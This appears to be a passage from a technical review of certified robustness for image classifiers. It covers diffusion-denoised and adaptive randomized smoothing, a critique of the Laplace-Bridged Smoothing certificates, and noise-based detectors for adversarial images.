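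| Classifier | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, noise-trained ResNet-50 | 62% | 52% | 45% | 39% | 34% | 29% |
| ImageNet, frozen ResNet-50, full access | 50% | 33% | 20% | 14% | 11% | 6% |
| ImageNet, frozen ResNet-50, query access | 48% | 31% | 19% | 12% | 7% | 4% |
| CIFAR-10, noise-trained ResNet-110 | 59% | 45% | 31% | 21% | 18% | 13% |
| CIFAR-10, frozen ResNet-110, full access | 56% | 41% | 28% | 19% | 16% | 13% |
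| CIFAR-10, frozen ResNet-110, query access | 45% | 20% | 15% | 13% | 11% | 10% |

With full access, the frozen network came within 4 points of the noise-trained one at every radius on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it was 12 to 25 points behind, though still far ahead of the same network without a denoiser, which reached 4% at radius 0.5. Having only query access lowered accuracy by at most a further 4 points on ImageNet but by up to 21 on CIFAR-10.

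The lowest CIFAR-10 figures mean very little, because a system that gave every image the same class would be certified correct on 10% of images. With query access, the vote's ordinary accuracy was only 21% at the noise levels used for radii 0.75 and 1.0, and 16% at those used for larger radii. A strong preference for one or two classes could therefore account for much of the certified accuracy at these radii.

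Salman and colleagues also used the method on commercial image classifiers from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, which they could only query.

### Diffusion models as denoisers

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the specially trained denoiser with a ready-made diffusion model. Diffusion models generate images by removing Gaussian noise, and they learn to do so at many noise levels. During training, the model receives

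√αₜ x + √(1 − αₜ) z, where z ~ N(0, I).

The time step t determines αₜ, which falls as t increases, so later steps have a fainter image and more noise.

Smoothing adds noise without making the image fainter, so the two formats have to be matched. Multiplying x + ε by √αₜ gives the right image strength and noise with standard deviation σ√αₜ. This equals √(1 − αₜ) when

σ² = (1 − αₜ)/αₜ.

The system solves this equation for αₜ and looks up the corresponding time step. These diffusion models use pixel values from −1 to 1, which doubles all distances, so σ = 0.5 on the usual scale becomes 1, and the equation gives αₜ = 0.5. The system multiplies the noisy image by √0.5, or about 0.71, and runs the model at that time step.

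The model estimates the noise, and subtracting the estimate ẑ gives a denoised image in a single step. Hedayatnia and colleagues show that, on the model's pixel scale, the result is

x + σ(z − ẑ).

The error in the image is therefore σ times the error in the noise estimate. In their measurements on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the denoised images differed more from the originals as σ grew, both in Euclidean distance and on a measure of visual similarity.

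To generate a new image, a diffusion model normally takes hundreds of steps, adding a little fresh noise after each estimate. Carlini and colleagues used only one step, partly to save computing time, since certification needs thousands of denoised copies. Even with one step, their CIFAR-10 system processed 825 copies per second, so 100,000 copies took about two minutes.

The second reason is accuracy, since fresh noise destroys information about the particular image the system is trying to recover. In the paper's examples, the full process gave sharp pictures with invented details, sometimes of a different class, while a single step gave blurry but mostly faithful ones. The blur comes from the training loss, because when many originals could have produced the same noisy image, their average minimizes the expected squared error.

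The accuracy argument applies only to samplers that add fresh noise. Carlini and colleagues also tested one that adds none and runs the denoising network 35 times per copy. At σ = 1 on CIFAR-10, it raised a frozen Wide ResNet's accuracy on denoised copies from 35.8% to 53.8%, but a vision transformer's only from 50.8% to 54.0%. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) proposes a certified method that steers the denoising over many steps.

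On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues used a frozen transformer with 88.6% clean accuracy and a single denoising step:

| Noise level σ | Accuracy of vote | Certified at 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The 71.1% was 14 percentage points higher than the best earlier result of any kind. At radius 3, the method did worse than several networks trained for smoothing. Newer systems have beaten these results, but most of them also adapt the classifier.

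### How much of the gain came from the denoiser

Carlini and colleagues changed the classifier as well as the denoiser. Hedayatnia and colleagues later tested the same CIFAR-10 diffusion model with a frozen ResNet-110, the architecture that Salman and colleagues had used, which makes it possible to separate the two effects. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was:

| Denoiser | Frozen classifier | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
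|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability loss | ResNet-110 | 56% | 41% | 28% | 19% |
| Diffusion | ResNet-110 | 61.4% | 45.2% | 30.6% | 23.0% |
| Diffusion | Wide ResNet | 70.6% | 55.7% | 40.0% | 26.1% |
| Diffusion | Vision transformer | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |

The diffusion model added about 3 to 5 points, enough to match the noise-trained ResNet-110. Replacing the ResNet-110 with the transformer added another 9 to 18 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from the better classifier, which was also trained on additional images. The comparison is rough because the second row comes from only 500 test images and has standard errors of about 2 points.

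One advantage of the diffusion model is that it is trained on many noise levels. Carlini and colleagues trained several otherwise similar models on restricted ranges of noise and measured a frozen transformer's accuracy on the denoised copies. At σ = 0.5, accuracy was 72.3% with the model trained on the full range, 60.1% with one trained only on σ = 0.5, and 16.2% with one trained only on σ = 0.25.

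Keeping the classifier frozen still lowers certified accuracy. In Hedayatnia and colleagues' small ImageNet test, certified accuracy at radius 1.5 was 40% with a frozen transformer, 49% with the same transformer fine-tuned on ordinary denoised images, and 56% with their own system.

### Choosing the noise level for each image

The σ that best balances certified radius and accuracy differs between images. A system can't simply pick σ separately for each input, because the smoothing theorem assumes the same noise at neighbouring inputs. An attacker might change the image just enough to change σ, and therefore the vote.

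*Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Jeong and Shin, 2023) arranges several noise levels in a cascade. The system starts with the strongest noise and returns the winning class if its vote share exceeds a threshold. Otherwise it tries the next weaker level. The certificate must also guarantee that no nearby input would stop at an earlier level with a different class. In one comparison, the cascade and a fine-tuned denoiser together raised the accuracy of the vote from 30.6% to 72.5% and certified accuracy at radius 2 from 12.6% to 14.1%.

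Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, choose the noise level with a separate vote:

1. An estimator network examines denoised copies of the image and votes for a noise level of 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0. The copies for this vote always have the same strong noise. A smoothing certificate gives a radius within which the chosen level can't change.
2. The classifier votes on the class, using the chosen noise level, and gets a certified radius of its own.
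3. The final radius is the smaller of the two.

Within that final radius, the noise level is constant, so the ordinary theorem applies. If the chosen noise level is stable up to a radius of 0.6 and the predicted class up to 0.9, the system certifies a radius of 0.6. Each vote has a failure probability of 0.05%, so the total is at most 0.1%. The proofs have been formalized in Lean, a computer proof checker.

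To train the estimator, Sun and colleagues certified each training image at every noise level, using only 100 noisy copies to save time. The estimator then learned to favour levels with larger radii. Its loss penalizes a choice less if the radius at that level is close to the largest.

With a frozen transformer on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was:

| Noise level | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
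|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 28.6% | 11.2% | 0% |
| Always 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 19.3% | 10.3% | 4.9% |
| Chosen for each image | 68.3% | 41.3% | 29.0% | 19.9% | 7.6% | 3.5% |

At every radius, at least one fixed noise level did better than the adaptive system. A constant σ of 0.5 beat it at every radius except 2, which that noise level can't certify. The adaptive system's advantage is its performance across the range of radii. Compared with a constant σ of 1.0, it scored 20 points higher at radius 0 and 1.4 points lower at radius 2. On ImageNet, it scored 28.0% at radius 1.5, below both of the fixed levels tested.

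In their main comparison, against the cascade, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier, so it was no longer frozen. At radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, their system reached 45.3% and the cascade 39.2%. On ImageNet, their system was ahead by 7 points at radius 1 but behind by 8 at radius 2. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image with 10,000 copies took 22.6 seconds, compared with 14.1 for a fixed noise level.

### Certifying features instead of classes

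Many AI systems use a frozen encoder to turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, which they pass to other components. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) averages the features over noisy copies of the image, because features vary continuously and can't be chosen by majority vote.

They measure changes by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for two feature vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. Let c be the average similarity between the features of noisy copies and those of the clean image, and let S = (1 + c)/2. After any change of length r to the input, the similarity between the averaged features and the original clean features is at least

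2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − r/σ) − 1, provided that Φ⁻¹(S) > r/σ.

This follows from the Lipschitz property of vote shares, which holds for any quantity between 0 and 1 averaged over Gaussian noise. For example, if c = 0.8 and σ = 0.5, then S = 0.9, and the similarity is still at least 0.57 after a change of length 0.25.

The bound also gives a guarantee for predictions if the system picks the class or caption whose stored vector is most similar to the features. The top choice's lead in similarity determines how far the features can turn before another choice becomes the most similar. Because the bound refers to the clean features, it guarantees that the smoothed system returns the clean prediction, which an ordinary smoothing certificate does not.

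Frozen encoders respond strongly to noise, so Xia and colleagues put a small denoiser in front and a second network, the mapper, behind to correct the features. They trained both to keep the features of noisy copies close to the clean ones. With CLIP as the encoder and σ = 0.5, certified accuracy was:

| Networks added to CLIP | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.3% | 37.0% | 25.3% | 6.6% |
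| Mapper | 52.1% | 42.9% | 34.2% | 29.8% |
| Denoiser | 70.1% | 61.5% | 52.1% | 46.7% |
| Both | 79.0% | 72.6% | 63.6% | 50.0% |

Ordinary majority voting with both networks gave nearly the same results, from 79.0% at radius 0.25 to 53.0% at radius 1. The test used only 50 ImageNet classes, so it was much easier than the usual 1,000-class test.

Matching photographs to captions was harder, because many captions have similar vectors and the top caption scores only slightly higher than the next. With SigLIP 2, another image encoder, the correct caption ranked first for 67.7% of clean images. At σ = 0.25, the method certified only 20.6% of images at radius 0.25.

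Xia and colleagues also protected the image encoder of LLaVA 1.5, a vision-language model, using eight noisy copies per image. Under one strong attack, this raised the share of correct captions from 1% to 63%. The attack could change every pixel value by up to 16 brightness steps, a total change of length about 24 on a 224 × 224 image. The certified radii in their experiments were around 1 or less, so the result is evidence of resistance to the tested attacks but does not guarantee resistance to others.

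### Clear pictures of the wrong class

Suppose strong noise hides a cat sitting on a lawn, and the denoiser has learned to associate lawns with dogs. If it produces a dog in 95% of the noisy copies at σ = 0.5, the vote is "dog" with a valid certified radius of 0.82, even though the original image shows a cat.

Jeong and Shin distinguish this *over-confidence* from *over-smoothing*, in which the noise has removed so much information that no class gets a high share of the votes. Over-smoothing is the safer failure because the system can abstain. An ideal denoiser would restore many subjects when it can't tell what the original showed.

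How often denoisers produce the wrong class is hard to measure. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) calls a denoised image "hallucinated" if the classifier doesn't give it the correct label. Carlini and colleagues' single-step results on CIFAR-10 imply the following rates under this definition:

| Frozen classifier | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
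|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 18.7% | 36.0% | 64.2% |
| Vision transformer | 15.1% | 28.4% | 49.2% |

These rates include faithful but blurry pictures that the classifier misreads. According to the 2024 paper, classifiers trained on clean images often misread such pictures. At σ = 1, the transformer was right 15 points more often than the Wide ResNet. So the Wide ResNet misread at least 15% of the copies even though they were still recognizable, and those errors can't be blamed on the denoiser alone.

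The rates also describe single copies, while a wrong answer gets a certificate only if most copies of an image are assigned to the same wrong class. Certified accuracy gives an upper limit on how often this happens. The certification procedure either abstains or returns a class with a positive radius, so every wrong answer it returns has a certificate. In Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet test, the share of such answers was therefore at most 17.2% at σ = 0.25, 22.9% at σ = 0.5 and 40.0% at σ = 1. Subtracting the share of abstentions would give the true figures. No direct count seems to have been published, although anyone running the procedure could record one.

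Over-confidence is especially harmful in Jeong and Shin's cascade, because a confident error under strong noise stops the search before the cascade tries weaker noise, where it might predict correctly. They therefore fine-tune the diffusion model to restore the same content each time when the original is recoverable, and varied content when it isn't.

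## Laplace-Bridged Smoothing: a certificate that assumes local linearity

A smoothing certificate needs thousands of noisy copies of each image because a network's vote shares have no simple formula. They would have one if the network's scores were linear. Laplace-Bridged Smoothing (LBS), which Lin and colleagues published in April 2026, treats an ordinary network as linear around each input and uses this approximation to compute a certified radius. But the paper's results imply that most of its CIFAR-10 certificates are false.

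### Calculating the agreement rate from derivatives

Let mᵢ(x) be the predicted class's lead over class i, and let ∇mᵢ be the gradient of that lead, the list of its slopes along each input coordinate. For short noise,

mᵢ(x + ε) ≈ mᵢ(x) + ∇mᵢ·ε.

The last term is the noise along one fixed direction, multiplied by the steepness of the lead. Each lead is therefore normal, with mean mᵢ(x) and standard deviation σ‖∇mᵢ‖. With two classes, this gives

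agreement rate ≈ Φ(m/(σ‖∇m‖)),

which is the flat-boundary formula with m/‖∇m‖ as the distance.

With more than two classes, the prediction holds only if all the leads stay positive. The leads are jointly normal, and the correlation between two of them is the cosine of the angle between their gradients. Standard software can compute the probability that all of them stay positive. In the red, blue and green example, the gradients of red's two leads are (3, 4) and (5, 12), and the cosine is 63/65, or 0.97. Noise that crosses the blue boundary has almost always crossed the nearer green one too, so the flip rate at σ = 0.5 is 2.28%, the same as for the green boundary alone.

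Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) built two estimators on this calculation in *Efficient Estimation of Local Robustness of Machine Learning Models*, the workshop version of their paper on average-case robustness. The Taylor estimator uses the leads and gradients at x. The MMSE (minimum mean squared error) estimator averages both over a few noisy copies of x, which gives the linear function that best fits the scores across the noise distribution.

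Unlike the Taylor estimator, the MMSE estimator can detect a shift in the average margin. For the CIFAR-10 boundary with a radius of curvature of 61, the true agreement rate at σ = 0.1 is about 50%. The MMSE estimator would return about the same rate, while the Taylor estimator would return 99.4%, the rate for a flat boundary.

Han and colleagues compared the MMSE and Taylor estimators with direct sampling, using 10,000 noisy copies per image, on images of digits and clothing and on the CIFAR photographs. The MMSE estimator was slightly more accurate than the Taylor estimator, and both matched sampling better at lower σ. The researchers don't give a noise level at which the estimates become unreliable, and any such level would depend on the network. Penalizing steep slopes during training made networks closer to linear, and the estimates then stayed accurate up to higher noise levels. The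 strongest penalty lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on clean images from 94% to 85%.

On one GPU, processing 50 CIFAR-10 images in batches at σ = 0.1 took 35 seconds with sampling, 2 seconds with the MMSE estimator using five noisy copies, and less than 1 second with the Taylor estimator.

The paper also gives an upper bound on the error when the boundary is quadratic. For two classes, this bound is too low by a factor of √d. The proof scales the noise so that its length is about σ, but then uses σ instead of σ/√d as the standard deviation of its component along a single direction.

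A network's confidence is a poor substitute for either estimator, because a softmax probability doesn't account for σ or the slopes. Han and colleagues trained a small classifier to distinguish CIFAR-10 images with high agreement rates from those with low ones, and its accuracy was 92%. Its accuracy was only 58% when the task was to distinguish images with high softmax probabilities from those with low ones. Each test used about 50 images. Images with low agreement tended to have neutral colours and little contrast between object and background.

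### How Laplace-Bridged Smoothing works

LBS applies the linear approximation to the network's features φ(x), the numbers that enter its last layer. The last layer multiplies them by a weight matrix W to produce the K class scores. The procedure is:

1. Compute the features of the clean image and the matrix J of their derivatives with respect to the input. Noise ε then changes the features by about Jε.
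2. Treat the last layer's weights as uncertain. The *Laplace approximation* replaces them with a normal distribution centred on the trained values, which is wide in directions where changing the weights hardly affects the training loss.
3. Combine the two into a normal distribution for the scores. Its mean is Wφ(x), the clean scores. The input noise contributes σ²WJJᵀWᵀ to the covariance, and the uncertain weights contribute two further terms.
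4. Replace this with a *Dirichlet distribution*, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1.
5. Pick the class with the largest Dirichlet parameter, draw 100,000 lists of probabilities, and count how often that class comes first.
6. Calculate the exact binomial lower bound p from this count and return the radius σΦ⁻¹(p).

The formula in step 4 is called the Laplace bridge. If score k has mean μₖ and variance vₖ, the Dirichlet parameter for class k is

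αₖ = (1/vₖ)(1 − 2/K + (e^μₖ/K²) Σₗ e^(−μₗ)).

Steps 5 and 6 follow Cohen and colleagues' procedure, except that the draws come from the Dirichlet distribution instead of the network. The method is fast because the network never processes a noisy image.

### Reported accuracy and speed

Lin and colleagues tested a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and a vision transformer on ImageNet, both trained without noise. Certified accuracy at σ = 0.5, with 100,000 draws, was:

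| Dataset and method | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, sampling, ordinary training | 8.4% | 4.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 9.8 |
| CIFAR-10, sampling, noise-trained | 63.4% | 51.8% | 41.4% | 21.8% | 9.8 |
| CIFAR-10, LBS, ordinary training | 85.4% | 83.4% | 81.1% | 75.2% | 0.7 |
| ImageNet, sampling, ordinary training | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 123.5 |
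| ImageNet, sampling, noise-trained | 56.5% | 52.7% | 45.4% | 34.6% | 123.5 |
| ImageNet, LBS, ordinary training | 67.0% | 62.5% | 58.2% | 46.5% | 10.8 |

The speed-up is greatest on small devices. On a Raspberry Pi 4, certifying one CIFAR-10 image with a compact network took 691 seconds by sampling and 1.4 seconds with LBS, which is 494 times faster.

Lin and colleagues conclude that LBS preserves the formal guarantee and removes the need for noise training. They interpret the gap between 8.4% and 85.4% as a strength of the method.

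### The check against direct sampling

The same gap also tests the certificates. Lin and colleagues don't make this comparison, so what follows is an inference from their published figures.

Sampling and LBS are supposed to estimate the same quantity, the share of noisy copies that the network assigns to a class. If LBS certifies an image as correct at radius 0, the correct class should receive more than half of the noisy copies. Sampling with 100,000 copies can confirm almost any true share above 50.5%, so if the LBS bounds were valid, sampling would score close to 85.4% or higher, but it scored 8.4%. For about 77% of all test images, or nine in ten of those that LBS certified as correct, the correct class apparently doesn't receive more than half of the noisy copies.

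The contradiction is greater at larger radii. Certifying a radius of 1.0 at σ = 0.5 requires a vote share of Φ(2), or 97.7%. According to LBS, the correct class reaches that share for 75.2% of images. If so, sampling would certify a radius of about 0.98 for each of those images, but it certified only 0.8% of images at radius 0.5.

Chance can't explain a difference this large, because each certificate is supposed to fail with a probability of at most 0.1%. Weight uncertainty doesn't explain it either. It makes LBS describe an average over slightly different last layers, but the trained network is at the centre of that average.

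The argument depends on the two rows describing similar networks, which seems safe to assume for CIFAR-10. The paper describes one ordinary training procedure for ResNet-110, and Salman and colleagues had also found that the majority vote of an ordinary ResNet-110 was right for at most 16% of images at the noise levels they reported.

The ImageNet comparison is less reliable. In the 2025 study of pre-trained models, a base-sized vision transformer kept 71% accuracy under noise with σ between 0.2 and 0.44. A vote accuracy of 0.4% at σ = 0.5 looks low for such a model, so that row may come from a different network.

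The same pattern appears when Lin and colleagues use uniform noise and measure a perturbation by the sum of its absolute pixel changes. At radius 3 on CIFAR-10, they report 81.0% certified accuracy for LBS without noise training, compared with 9.1% for sampling. They acknowledge that their derivation covers only Gaussian noise.

### What the linear approximation misses

The derivation starts from a change "with sufficiently small norm", meaning noise small enough that the network is nearly linear along it. On CIFAR-10, the noise has a norm of about 28 at σ = 0.5 and 6.7 even at σ = 0.12, the lowest level in the paper's tests. The derivatives at x describe the network very close to the clean image and give no information about how it behaves at these distances.

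A linear approximation at x can represent how noise spreads the scores but not how it shifts their mean. The average of Jε is zero, so the mean of the approximate scores always equals the clean scores. If strong noise drives nearly every copy of a cat into the "frog" region, LBS still starts from the clean scores, which favor "cat". Its chosen class will therefore usually be the clean prediction, and its accuracy at radius 0 will mostly reflect clean accuracy. This would explain how a network whose vote has collapsed can score 85.4%.

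It would also explain why training the network with noise slightly lowered the certified accuracy of LBS, even though such training greatly improves ordinary smoothing. Lin and colleagues suggest that noise training brings the classes' scores closer together and increases their variance, which makes the Dirichlet approximation more conservative. A simpler explanation is that LBS gives higher certified accuracy when the network is accurate and confident on clean images, and noise training reduces both accuracy and confidence there.

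### Errors from the Dirichlet step

The Dirichlet step can produce a false certificate even when the classifier is exactly linear. Suppose there are two classes with scores cx₁ and −cx₁, the input has x₁ = 1, the noise level is σ = 1, and the weights are known exactly. The boundary is at x₁ = 0, so the distance margin is 1. The true vote share is Φ(1), or 84%, for every positive c, because multiplying all the scores by the same number changes no prediction. The Laplace bridge gives:

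| c | Estimated vote share | Radius from that share | True distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84% | 1.0 | 1 |
| 1 | 94% | 1.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 99.7% | 2.8 | 1 |
| 3 | 99.9998% | 4.6 | 1 |

With 100,000 draws, the sampling limit would reduce the last radius to about 3.8, still nearly four times too large. The estimate is accurate only when the scores vary little under noise. For larger scores, the formula treats confidence as stability. It also uses only the variance of each score and ignores how the two scores vary together. Here they move in opposite directions, which makes their difference vary more.

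Lin and colleagues do prove a bound on the error of this step. It limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, to a constant times the size of the score covariance, plus smaller terms. The bound has several gaps as support for a certificate:

- It assumes that the covariance is small, which is the first row of the table but not the others.
- It compares the Dirichlet distribution with the normal distribution from step 3. The linearization has already happened by then, so its error doesn't count.
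- The proof gives the Dirichlet distribution a prescribed mean and covariance. With more than two classes, a Dirichlet distribution generally has too few parameters to match both.
- The procedure never subtracts any approximation error from the estimated share.

The final radius allows for error only through the binomial bound, which covers only the randomness of the Dirichlet draws. Drawing ten times as many samples would make the estimated share more precise but would not correct the underlying error in it.

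### Contradictory certificates at neighbouring inputs

The smoothing theorem also requires the base classifier to stay the same as the input changes. LBS builds a new linear model at every input, so its estimated shares can change abruptly.

Suppose an input has one coordinate x, and the two scores are 5 tanh(50x) and its negative. The first score rises from about −5 to 5 within a narrow band around zero and is nearly flat elsewhere. At x = 0.1, the first class leads by 10 and the slope is close to zero, so LBS treats the prediction as almost unaffected by noise. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 draws, it returns the maximum radius of about 1.9. At x = −0.1, it returns the same radius for the other class.

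These inputs are 0.2 apart, so each lies well inside the other's certified region, and the certificates contradict each other. The classifier actually assigns 58% of the noisy copies at x = 0.1 to the first class, which gives a radius of 0.1.

One could avoid the contradiction by using the linear model built at x for every nearby input too. With exact vote shares, the certificate would then be valid for the linear model but not for the network.

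### Checking a fast estimate against real noisy copies

A fast estimate of the vote share doesn't have to come from a sound approximation if someone measures its errors. Park and colleagues measure how much their surrogate, the trained copy of the base classifier, overestimates the vote share compared with binomial bounds from real noisy copies of the images. With M calibration images, they subtract the ⌈(M + 1)(1 − γ)⌉-th smallest overestimate from the surrogate's estimate. For 999 images and γ = 5%, this is the 950th smallest.

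If each binomial bound fails with probability at most β, the corrected share is valid for a new image from the same source with probability at least 1 − β − γ. This argument does not require the network to be linear or the surrogate to be accurate, but an inaccurate surrogate produces a large allowance and small radii.

The published figures show roughly how this correction would affect LBS on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network. LBS estimates the correct class's share at 97.7% or more for 75.2% of images, but sampling confirms a majority for only 8.4%. So for at least 66.8% of images, the estimate is too high by about 47 percentage points or more. An allowance that covers 95% of images would have to be at least that large. Even an estimate of 100% would then fall to 53% or less, and the largest possible radius would be about 0.04.

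## How inputs altered to cross a boundary react to noise

Adversarial examples can directly test whether a high agreement rate means that a prediction is trustworthy. The classifier gets these examples wrong, so if stability under noise is a sign of correctness, noise should change its predictions for them much more often than for ordinary images. Experiments since 2015 have often found this, but the result depends on the strength of the noise and on how far the attack pushed the image past the boundary.

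### Early measurements on digits and photographs

Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, tested a linear classifier and a small convolutional network on MNIST digits, and the early network OverFeat on ImageNet. For each classifier, they made 125 adversarial images by searching for the smallest change that produced a randomly chosen wrong class. They then drew 100 noisy copies of each adversarial image and of its original, and counted how many kept their class. The variance of the noise ranged from 1/32 to 32 times the variance of the adversarial change.

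Under noise, the original images kept their class much more often than the adversarial images did. But the noise had to be considerably stronger than the adversarial change to push all the adversarial images out of the wrong class, so they weren't isolated points. On ImageNet, usually either every noisy copy of an image kept its class or every copy switched.

Flat boundaries would explain much of this. OverFeat's input has 146,523 dimensions, so noise with the same length as the adversarial change typically moves the image only 1/383 of that length towards or away from a given boundary. An adversarial image that lies past the boundary by 1% of the length of the change would keep its wrong class in more than 99.9% of noisy copies. If the noise had 32 times the variance, the image would keep that class in 75% of copies. At that higher variance, an original image whose distance from the boundary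 is half the length of the change would still be 34 standard deviations away from it. The search for the smallest change stops just past the boundary, which is enough to make the adversarial images less stable than the originals.

### Farther from the boundary but less stable

Other attacks push inputs further past the boundary. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, used projected gradient descent, which keeps increasing the network's error after the class has changed. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, the straight path from an original image to its adversarial version crossed the boundary 43% of the way along, on average. The mean distance to the nearest boundary was 0.27 for natural images and 0.37 for adversarial ones. A flat boundary at that point on the path would make the second distance 57/43, or 1.33, times the first, which is close to the measured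 ratio of 1.37.

Noise consistently shifted the scores of adversarial images towards the true class, while the scores of natural images tended not to move in any particular direction. By the flat-boundary formula, however, the adversarial images should be slightly more stable, with an agreement rate of 99.99% at σ = 0.1 compared with 99.7% for natural images.

Both findings can be true because the distance depends only on the nearest point on the boundary, while noise moves the image in all directions. Roth and colleagues plotted the true class's average probability on planes through the original and adversarial images. The adversarial images lay in a cone-shaped region with the true class on either side. Such a boundary bends towards the adversarial image and away from the natural one.

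Suppose the boundary has a radius of curvature of 41.5 in every direction, a value chosen for illustration. The effective-distance calculation for a CIFAR-10 image gives:

| Noise level σ | Effective distance, adversarial | Effective distance, natural | Agreement, adversarial | Agreement, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.28 | practically 100% | practically 100% |
| 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.36 | practically 100% | practically 100% |
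| 0.1 | 0 | 0.64 | 50% | practically 100% |
| 0.15 | −0.46 | 1.10 | 0.1% | practically 100% |

The adversarial image starts farther from the boundary than the other image, but its effective distance is smaller once σ exceeds about 0.037. At σ = 0.05, neither prediction changes, but the adversarial image's effective distance has already fallen by a quarter. A detector that uses scores could pick up this drop before any predicted class changes.

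In the experiments, adding noise to the altered inputs made the true class more probable, but usually not enough for the classifier to predict it. The change in scores was still enough to detect the attack.

In *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024), Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues compared natural and adversarial images by the noise level at which 70% of noisy copies keep their class. For large networks on MNIST and ImageNet, this level was significantly lower for adversarial images. The difference could come from attacks that stop just past the boundary, but they also found that paths between adversarial images cross boundaries at much higher angles than paths between natural images.

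### Detecting altered images with noise

In *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) built a detector on two properties of natural images: a gradient-based attack can reach a boundary in a few steps, but random noise rarely crosses one. In high dimensions, even a flat boundary gives an image both properties. They expected an altered image to lack at least one of them. Noise will change the image's prediction if it lies just past a boundary. If it lies deep inside the wrong region, noise will have little effect, but a new attack will need many steps to move it out.

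The detector therefore runs two checks:

1. It adds Gaussian noise and measures the total change in the class probabilities.
2. It attacks the image and counts the steps until the class changes.

A large result on either check flags the image. Yu and colleagues stress that the noise check is not enough by itself, because an image deep inside the wrong class's region has a high agreement rate and so passes.

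The detector by Roth and colleagues uses only noise. It measures how much the noise raises each class's score relative to the predicted class's score and compares this with the usual rise for clean images. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) describes an even simpler detector for medical images. It adds noise with σ = 0.03 to a chest X-ray, brain scan or retinal photograph and flags the image if the output of a two-class network changes by more than twice the standard deviation for clean images.

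The table shows the results against standard attacks that ignored the detector:

| Detector | Images | Altered images detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 99.1% | 0.2% |
| Roth and colleagues | ImageNet, five networks | 99.6% to 99.9% | 0.3% to 1.9% |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet, changes up to 0.03 per pixel | 97.6% to 98.1% | 5% |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet, changes up to 0.1 per pixel | 57.0% to 89.6% | 5% |
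| Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska | Medical, average of nine networks and four attacks | 94.8% | 3.0% |

Roth and colleagues also trained a second classifier to recover the true class from the score changes. For the Wide ResNet, this raised accuracy on altered images from 2.6% to 92.7% and lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.2 percentage points.

All these detectors need the classifier's predictions on natural images to be stable under the added noise. The ImageNet network in Yu and colleagues' tests tolerated σ = 0.1, but their CIFAR-10 network tolerated only 0.01, and they advise against using the detector on networks that tolerate so little noise. False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. If one medical image in 1,000 were altered, a detector with the average rates in the table would raise about 30 false alarms for each altered image it caught.

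Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues showed in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that thirteen published defences, including those of Roth and Yu, failed against attackers who adapted to them.

### CLIP under weak noise

CLIP classifies an image by picking the caption, such as "a photo of a dog", whose feature vector is most similar to the image's. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, measured how far noise moves the image's features. If φ(x) is the feature vector of image x and n is the noise, their measure of *drift* is

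τ = ‖φ(x + n) − φ(x)‖ / ‖φ(x)‖.

Xing and colleagues found that adversarial images had unusually low drift under uniform noise of up to 1/255 or 4/255 per pixel, which they call *false stability*. When the noise became stronger, drift rose disproportionately for adversarial images. They averaged the drift over 100 random images from each of 16 datasets.

They treat the features as linear near the image, so the drift is about ‖Jn‖, where J is the matrix of the features' derivatives and n is the noise. They argue that an attack follows the directions in which the features respond most, while random noise has only a tiny component along those directions. But noise added to a clean image also has only a tiny component along any fixed direction. At a given noise strength, the average of ‖Jn‖² depends only on the sum of the squared derivatives, so the explanation works only if that sum is smaller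 at the adversarial image, which they don't show. A linear approximation also can't explain the disproportionate rise, because it makes drift proportional to noise strength for every image.

Xing and colleagues used low drift as the trigger for a defence. If τ is below 0.2, the system makes a *counterattack*, changing the image by up to 4/255 per pixel to move its features as far as possible from where they are. Average results over the 16 datasets were:

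| Largest change per pixel by attacker | Adversarial accuracy, before → after defence | Clean accuracy, before → after defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 2.7% → 39.2% | 61.5% → 59.8% |
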